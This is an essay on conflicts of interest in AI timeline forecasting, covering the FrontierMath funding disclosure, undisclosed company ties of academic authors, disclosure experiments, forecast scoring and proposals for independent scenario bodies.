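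On its fundraising page, the group cites visitors to its website, a New York Times article and praise from Anthropic's Jack Clark. An early, frightening forecast attracts more such attention than a late one. The group also has a policy interest now that it has published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that illustrates its recommendations to US policymakers. Forecasts of rapid progress make those recommendations look more urgent.

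Forecasters also want to have been right. Kokotajlo and his colleagues grade their own scenario and choose which measures to include and how to combine them. A group that became famous for the year 2027 could easily grade itself generously. But a reputation for accuracy is worth little unless the forecaster admits mistakes, and this group has published changes to its forecasts in both directions. Kokotajlo says their top priority is "being correct". His shift to a 2030 forecast is good evidence for that, because it drew unwelcome headlines and weakened the case for urgency.

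### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, supplies data used by many other forecasters and by the officials who wrote the UK scenarios. In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. Epoch kept them unpublished so that developers could not train their models on the answers. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email.

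On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25 per cent of the FrontierMath problems, compared with about 2 per cent for the next-best model. A revised version of Epoch's paper, dated the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support, which the four earlier versions had not mentioned. In January a contractor on the project drew attention to this in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, which said that Epoch had not told the mathematicians about the funding, even on the day of the announcement, and that some of the paper's named authors probably did not know.

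Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch requested this permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

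Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote in reply to the forum post that the contract had prevented disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch accepted more of the blame in its statement, writing that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch had told some of them, without naming the company.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and OpenAI staff denied having done so. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing o3 on the 50 reserved problems, which Epoch was still preparing. Commenters on the post pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. OpenAI could have scored many experimental models on FrontierMath and kept whatever changes helped, while its rivals had to wait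 for Epoch to test their finished models. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer wrote of the benchmark's "collapse".

The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. According to a press report republished by BusinessGhana, OpenAI had probably reached 25 per cent with a version that used more computing power, and had also published a lower score in December. The gap is therefore poor evidence of cheating, but it illustrates a wider pattern that Sarma and colleagues describe, in which outside testers often get substantially lower scores than developers report. A developer can also influence a ranking without funding it. Meta's entry in a public leaderboard was a specially tuned version of Llama 4 that differed substantially from the one it released.

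Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It now states OpenAI's funding and exclusive access next to the FrontierMath scores, and Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the notice.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving since 2022. It also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not how much each paid. Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and chip stocks, so it gains if the industry does well. Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners and does not recommend policies. Readers can now take these ties into account, which the mathematicians could not do in 2024.

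The test contained errors despite the disclosure. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, together 42 per cent of the total. Those errors could have distorted every developer's score. For a forecaster tracking progress, they may have mattered more than OpenAI's money did. But the two problems are connected, because the secrecy and OpenAI's ownership left few outsiders able to look for mistakes.

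### Professors with companies

University researchers can have undisclosed ties too. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies, including Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded World Labs, was also one of the three leaders whom California's governor asked for advice on AI.

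The article argued that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Lawmakers who followed that advice would probably regulate AI companies later. Casper and colleagues compare this argument with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' calls for more research, although they acknowledge that supporters of evidence-based AI policy are a varied group.

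According to a note added to the article in October 2024, several authors had "unlisted affiliations" and were giving their personal views. The note does not name the authors or the companies. It appeared before Casper and colleagues published their criticism, so it is not a reply to them, and there seems to be no fuller answer.

The omission is a fault even if the article is right. Casper and colleagues named no company ties for the other 12 authors, who reached the same conclusion. The five with company ties also had little hope of hiding jobs that anyone could look up, but a busy official who sees a list of universities has no reason to look. Casper and colleagues want more regulation, including rules that would produce more evidence about AI's risks. That gave them a motive to examine this article closely, but their finding is easy to verify.

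### A small circle

Sarma and colleagues found that most influential models of AI timelines come from a single team or person. Independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. In climate science and economics, by contrast, rival groups compare models with one another and with actual events.

The people and institutions also overlap. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimated when developers could afford as much computing power as the human brain uses. Tom Davidson's 2023 model examined how quickly AI could speed up its own development. Cotra and Davidson both wrote for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is Epoch's largest funder. Cotra later helped write METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss record. The AI Futures Project uses METR's and Epoch's measurements, and its members defer partly to one another's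 estimates. Cotra and Kokotajlo also gave feedback on the RAND review, for which AI companies' models did the primary drafting.

Forecasters who share data and friends tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n equally good forecasters have an average correlation of r, their combined estimate is only as reliable as one from this many independent forecasters:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters would provide less information than two independent ones, and so would a hundred. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation among AI forecasters.

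AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* suggests a non-financial reason for shared errors: people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. The essay concerns estimates of the risk of human extinction, which nobody can score, whereas events can disprove a forecast of when AI will replace programmers within a few years. The people making these estimates also disagree. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, and few participants changed their minds after months of discussion.

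### Surveys and prediction markets

Forecasts from much larger groups have also moved earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. On the prediction website Metaculus, the median for human-level AI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus's definition is easier to meet than many others, which probably makes its date earlier but does not alone explain the 37-year shift.

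These groups are not fully independent of the companies. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that most computer science professors have at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. People with a stake in AI can also try to influence prediction markets, especially on questions about the distant future that attract few traders. Sarma and colleagues count a European assessment as independent support for dates between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, although it reviewed the same evidence and RAND published it too.

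Still, company influence is unlikely to explain the whole shift. Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets often moved quickly after major model releases, when anyone could try the new systems. Developers would have had to mislead thousands of researchers and forecasters who could test the products themselves. The surveys and markets are therefore good evidence for the direction of the change, but much weaker evidence for any particular year.

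The newest panel in the RAND review is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in November 2025. The panel's median expert expected AI to matter by 2040 about as much as a "technology of the century". Members disagreed widely about specific milestones. A quarter gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less.

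## Remedies: disclosure, outside review and independent scenario bodies

Forecasters outside the AI companies often have ties to them, so a government cannot solve the problem just by choosing a different author. It can require authors to declare their interests or publish their models. It can also pay someone outside to check the work, track how accurate forecasts prove to be, or commission scenarios from a body with no stake in the result. These remedies are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and the stronger ones cost more and require more from developers. Most of the evidence on them comes from medicine, pollution control, climate research and public finance, because hardly anyone has tried them on AI forecasts.

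### Disclosure of interests

Disclosing a conflict of interest should help in two ways. Readers can discount the advice, and advisers who want people to believe them have a reason to avoid the conflict. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) think disclosure would probably work if everyone were rational and well informed, but their experiments suggest that real advisers and readers behave differently.

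In the best-known experiment, which Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, described, students guessed the value of coins in six jars. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisers" examined the jars closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and others earned more if the estimator guessed high. Cain, whose dissertation gives the details, reports these averages for jars worth $18.16 on average:

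| What the adviser gained from | Did the estimator know? | Average advice | Advice above the adviser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but by less than $2.50, while the advice had risen by $4. They guessed less accurately and earned less than estimators who knew nothing about the conflict. Showing people the true values in the last three rounds did not help.

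Advisers may exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expect readers to discount their advice. They may also feel that the warning makes biased advice fair. Loewenstein and colleagues found stronger evidence for the second explanation, since people judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. A minority of the advisers who changed their advice in response to disclosure became more restrained.

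Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, people chose between two dice that offered prizes, one with more than twice the expected value of the other. Some advisers received a prize only if the person chose the worse die. When these advisers recommended that die, 52 per cent of people took it if they did not know about the conflict, and 81 per cent did if the adviser had disclosed it. People who received the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they felt that refusing would amount to calling the adviser corrupt. The pressure eased if they learned of the conflict from someone else, chose in private or had time to think.

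Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these studies often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Such advisers are a poor model of AI developers, many of whom sincerely believe their own forecasts.

Experiments on doctors give mixed results. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) at Harvard summarises one in which doctors were less willing to believe and act on a trial if industry had funded it, even if the trial was large and well designed. But *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports that a funding disclosure made no difference to how Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a fictitious drug. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that such disclosures had a large effect on general practitioners'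 confidence in a trial's conclusions.

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports the most realistic test, a trial at a medical journal that randomly decided which of 838 reviewers would see authors' declarations. On a scale of 1 to 5, reviewers gave papers an average of 2.74 with the declarations and 2.70 without them. Papers whose authors had declared a conflict averaged 2.96 with the declarations and 2.85 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The reviewers nevertheless thought they could correct for a disclosed conflict. The declarations made no clear difference to the scores, but the trial does not show that the papers deserved lower ones.

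Readers can learn from a declaration that an interest exists, but not how much to adjust for it. In medicine, they have Xie and Zhou's estimate that the reported cost per year of healthy life is about a third lower in sponsored analyses than in others, but nobody has measured an equivalent figure for AI scenarios.

Disclosure is still worth requiring because it takes little effort and helps officials decide which documents to check first. The experiments suggest some improvements. The department could collect the declarations itself and attach them to the document, so that officials do not learn of a conflict from the adviser in person. Each declaration could name the decision at stake and the outcome the author would prefer. Officials could also read a second opinion from someone without a conflict alongside the document. Loewenstein and colleagues found that this could help under near-perfect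 conditions.

### Publishing the model and its data

Readers who have a model's equations and inputs can change an assumption and see how the result changes, so they do not have to guess how much to discount it. Anthropic's economists published enough for readers to see how heavily workers' income depends on the supply of capital, and Shell published enough emissions data for Brecha and colleagues to test its scenarios.

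A case from climate economics shows both the value of publication and its limits. In April 2024 researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published an estimate in *Nature* of how much global warming would reduce incomes. That November an international network of central banks used the estimate in its climate scenarios, which many banks and supervisors rely on. Other economists reran the analysis with the published data and found that removing Uzbekistan, whose figures were faulty, cut the projected loss of world output in 2100 under high emissions from 62 per cent to 23 per cent. The Potsdam researchers corrected the data and still projected large losses, but *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025.

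The error was easier to find because the data were public. But the journal's reviewers had missed it, and the central banks were already using the estimate before anyone pointed out the problem. Publication only helps if someone has the time and skill to check the work, and few researchers have tried to reproduce the influential models of AI timelines.

Companies also decide what to publish. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity" in the AI industry and recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and for outsiders who test AI models. Whistleblowers matter most for forecasts that a company never releases. An Exxon employee could have revealed the company's internal projections, while a law requiring Exxon to publish the data behind its public statements might not have.

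Some data would help competitors or attackers, so full publication is not always sensible. Sarma and colleagues suggest that developers share figures on AI's role in AI research with regulators or independent evaluators, possibly through a trusted consortium. They expect this would require an industry agreement or government help. The public would then have to trust whoever sees the data.

### Paid outside review before official use

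A government can pay specialists to check a company's model before relying on its results, as England does with drug companies' models. The reviewers need the working model, the private data behind it and permission to publish their own figures. How well the review works also depends on who chooses and pays the reviewers.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more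 for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully and passed far fewer factories that were breaking the limit. The factories then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Remeasuring pollution is also easier than checking a forecast for 2030. But auditors of an AI scenario could remeasure many of its inputs, such as how much code AI writes or how often people have to help it finish a task.

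AI companies are about to hire auditors under a system closer to Gujarat's old one. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 and have since agreed on dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors' work.

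*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord also does not specify who is qualified to audit, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is sound because other industries have had the same problem. Loewenstein and colleagues note that the accounting firms that audited Enron and WorldCom also sold them consulting services, and that banks could hire and fire the agencies that rated their mortgage securities.

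According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditors are to "monitor model safety", and the controls should stop models from gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways. The announced terms do not mention forecasts or scenarios. The government could add them at modest cost, since an auditor who already has access to a company's records could also check the figures in its public forecasts. It would be safer for the government to choose and pay the auditor, then recover the money from the companies.

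Even a well-paid, independent reviewer may not question which scenarios the company chose. Reviews also take time. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and an AI model can go out of date in little more time than that.

### Scored forecasts

Forecasts with dates and probabilities let officials judge authors by their accuracy. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

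Officials could score a forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. At 60 per cent, his squared error would be (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
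| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The squared distance rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q but states p, the score they should expect is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

When forecasts are scored by squared error, forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who privately believes 40 per cent but says 60 per cent should expect to score 0.04 worse, which is the square of the gap between the two. That penalty is small if the higher number helps to raise money or pass a law, so scoring will restrain companies only if officials give less weight to forecasters with poor records.

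One forecast cannot reveal bias. If no model trains its successor by 2029, Clark may have exaggerated, or he may have been right about the odds and the less likely outcome happened. A long series of forecasts can distinguish these explanations. Suppose a company gives 60 per cent to each of ten unrelated events and only four happen. An honest, accurate forecaster would do that badly about one time in six. If the company makes a hundred such forecasts and only 40 come true, the chance of doing that badly through bad luck is less than one in 10,000. The company's probabilities were too high by about 20 percentage points.

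A Brier score measures the size of forecast errors but not their direction, so a reviewer looking for bias should also subtract the share of events that happened from the average stated probability. A positive result means the forecasts were too high overall. If that persists for years and high forecasts serve the company's interest, it would be good evidence of bias, although an honest mistake could produce the same pattern.

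AI forecasts are usually related. If progress is faster than expected, dozens of them will come true together. If the average correlation between outcomes were only 0.1, officials would learn about as much from a hundred forecasts as from nine independent ones. They would therefore need questions on many subjects, such as hiring, electricity use, security incidents and sales as well as test scores.

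They would also need exact wording and an outside judge. In the same interview, Clark said that a system able to make a better version of itself on request would more likely than not exist by the end of 2028. If a company had such a system but chose not to use it, this forecast would be right and the other one wrong. Anthropic would hold much of the evidence needed to settle either forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts that 169 participants made in the 2022 tournament about AI and other dangers, using 38 questions that had definite answers by mid-2025. Specialists and people with strong forecasting records were about equally accurate overall. That makes it harder to argue that only insiders can forecast, although the questions also covered subjects such as nuclear war and pandemics.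 Sarma and colleagues cite an older analysis of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts were similar to those of non-experts.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is building a longer record of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the panel's forecasts of AI's effects on AI research, company values and hiring. Developers could answer the same questions before seeing the panel's forecasts. Officials could then compare the two groups' errors on the same events.

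Scoring forecasts helps least with the most important decisions. Officials cannot wait until 2029 to learn whether Clark was right. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different policy. Such forecasts are more useful to a government, but nobody can score them if the government does not adopt the policy. Authors who publish scenarios without probabilities could at least include forecasts of early signs that one scenario or another is coming true.

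### Three existing bodies

An independent scenario body goes further than the other remedies because someone other than the company chooses the question, the axes and the futures. Governments already have several bodies that do related work on the climate and the economy.

| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Data | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central banks' climate scenario network | Central banks and supervisors run it; academic teams do the modelling | Members and charitable foundations | Mostly public; publishes its results | Gave supervisors a common set, but used the retracted income estimate |
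| Scenarios used by the UN climate panel | Governments and observer bodies nominate authors; an elected bureau selects them | Governments fund the panel; research grants fund most scenarios | Research teams submit scenarios to a public database | Wide range, but from a fairly small modelling community |
| Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility | The finance minister, with a parliamentary committee's consent | The Treasury | A legal right to government information | Publishes its errors; was too optimistic about productivity for years |

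The central banks' Network for Greening the Financial System is the closest model for a shared set of AI scenarios. Its members supervise banks and do not sell energy, so they have little reason to favour oil or solar power. The network's experience with the retracted paper shows that independence from industry does not prevent mistakes. The Potsdam Institute, whose researchers wrote the paper, also supplies one of the network's main models, so the network was relying on a small circle of experts.

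The UN climate panel wrote its own set of emissions scenarios in 2000 but later left that work to researchers. It now collects scenarios, checks them and sorts them by the warming they would cause. For its latest full assessment, research teams submitted more than 3,000, and the panel sorted 1,202 of them this way. Oil companies can contribute too, as Shell has done. This approach avoids a single official view of the future. But when a few models produce many of the scenarios, the large number can give a false impression of variety. Governments also have a say in the panel's summary, which they approve line by line.

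Britain created the Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010 because people suspected that finance ministers chose convenient forecasts. Of the three bodies, it has the strongest right to data, but even that has failed. In 2024 the office reviewed its March forecast and found that the Treasury had not told it about £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' budgets. Its right to information is of limited use when it does not know what to ask for. The law also forbids the office to consider the effects of policies other than the government's own, which protects it from political arguments but prevents it from showing Parliament the alternatives.

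### The nearest equivalents for AI

No existing AI body combines independence from developers, a right to their data and the job of writing scenarios.

| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Access to developers' data | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | Support comes through the UN | No power to demand it | An annual summary of existing research |
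| International AI Safety Report | The UK government chose the chair; countries nominate advisers | The UK government funds the secretariat | Published research and comments from companies | Reviews of evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards |
| Government AI institutes, such as those in Britain and the United States | Governments | Governments | Voluntary agreements to test models | Tests and technical research |

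The UN panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objection of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The panel's broad membership could help it notice futures that American and British experts overlook, but it has to rely on evidence that others provide.

The International AI Safety Report draws on about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio. Two interim updates came out in late 2025 because AI was changing too quickly for an annual report to keep up. The report is a good source for independent scenario writers, though it reviews evidence and contains few detailed scenarios of its own.

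Government institutes have the most direct contact with developers' models, sometimes before release, but they depend on the companies' cooperation. A company that dislikes an institute's findings could become less helpful. Tests also show only what current models can do, not how soon developers expect the next ones.

### RAND's case for independence and the objections

Sarma and colleagues at RAND argue that models of AI progress should face the same kind of hostile scrutiny as climate models, intelligence forecasts and economic projections. Outsiders would challenge the main assumptions, test how much the results depend on them and compare predictions with events. The researchers want this capacity spread across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships, so that it survives if one of them loses its funding or independence. They also want to bring in economists,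 cognitive scientists and historians of technology, and to learn why experts disagree instead of pressing them to agree.

Sarma and colleagues urge governments and charities to pay for more independent testing of AI capabilities, and they name RAND among the organisations that already do this work. Their argument does not depend on who receives the money, but officials should notice that RAND could benefit from its own recommendation.

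The most practical objection is that outsiders lack the developers' data and cannot match their salaries. Without that data, even a fully independent team might produce scenarios that are badly wrong. Lawmakers could give the team access to the data, but hiring enough people who understand it would be harder.

Governments also have interests, and may want scenarios that justify a budget, favor a national industry or make a rival country look threatening. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. An official who relied on the center's view of European rules would face the same problem as one who relied on a company's view.

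British energy planning offers evidence that public commissioning can narrow the range of futures people consider. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Mander and colleagues, 2026) discusses more than 80 energy scenarios from 2000 to 2009. Only one included a fall in energy demand to about the level Britain reached in 2022, 21 per cent below that of 2002. Many included large-scale carbon capture at coal plants by 2022, but Britain built no such plants and has since stopped burning coal for electricity. Renewable energy grew more than tenfold, faster than in most scenarios.

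Ten energy and climate experts met in February 2026 to discuss the reasons. Several said that government departments had commissioned much of the work and shaped its assumptions. Planners treated the assumption that demand would rise as neutral, but the assumption that it would fall as political. Some also worried that Britain's independent climate advisers were repeating the pattern. Not everyone thought the old scenarios were unreasonable, and one modeller argued that carbon capture had looked mature at the time.

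These experts were looking back at their own field, and the one scenario that came close to actual demand was from the Tyndall Centre, which also published the review. Ten people in a workshop cannot establish what caused the omissions. But the scenarios differed greatly from what happened, and oil companies did not write most of them. An official set of AI scenarios could go wrong in the same way, particularly if every department has to use it. GO-Science's set for 2030 already lacks a future in which countries agree to slow AI down, and that omission did not require a request from an AI company.

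These objections apply more to a single official set of scenarios than to independent scenario bodies in general. They support having several teams that share access to data but have different employers and start from different questions.

### A possible design

A legislature could set up a small public office that holds the data and pays rival teams to write scenarios. The office would check the teams' facts without choosing among their scenarios.

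| Part of the design | Rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Fixed single terms, legislative approval, no recent work for a developer and no shares in one | Excludes some of the best-informed people |
| Funding | A levy on large developers, with the budget fixed for five years | Developers will lobby over the levy |
| Data rights | Quarterly figures on AI's share of research, computing power and test results, plus internal forecasts | Leaks could help competitors or attackers |
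| Rival sets | Three teams write separately, and each includes a stall and a deliberate slowdown | Officials lose the convenience of one baseline |
| Dissent | Teams publish the futures they rejected, and members can publish signed objections | Politicians can quote whichever view suits them |
| Scoring | Each team makes at least 50 short-term forecasts a year, and an outside judge settles them | Teams may prefer questions that are easy to settle |

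The right to see companies' internal forecasts would be the office's most valuable and most controversial. It would let the office compare what a company tells officials with what it tells its own managers, which nobody could do with Exxon until decades later. Executives might respond by writing less down. The office could limit that by asking for forecasts that companies need anyway, such as those behind orders for chips and electricity. It could read sensitive records on the company's premises and publish ranges instead of exact figures. If a company refused to let it publish evidence behind a finding, the office would have to say so.

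Developers should be free to submit scenarios under their own names. They may know something that the three teams do not, and officials could then see where a company's scenarios differ from the others.

Funding is a minor problem. As a rough guide, 60 staff at $250,000 each would cost $15 million a year, three outside teams at $2 million each would add $6 million, and secure data systems and judging would add perhaps $4 million. The $25 million total is an eighth of what Anthropic alone has committed to policy research. The salaries are guesses, and competition for staff could easily double them.

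Time is a bigger problem. A new office would need a law, a director, security clearances and at least a year of forecasts before its scores meant much. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest credible timelines are right, many of the institutions they recommend would not be ready in time. A department could start sooner by paying two university teams to write competing scenarios, asking the developers to answer the same set of dated questions, and having the auditors hired under the White House accord confirm the figures the companies cite. Without legal rights to the data, though, the teams would depend on what the companies agreed to show them.
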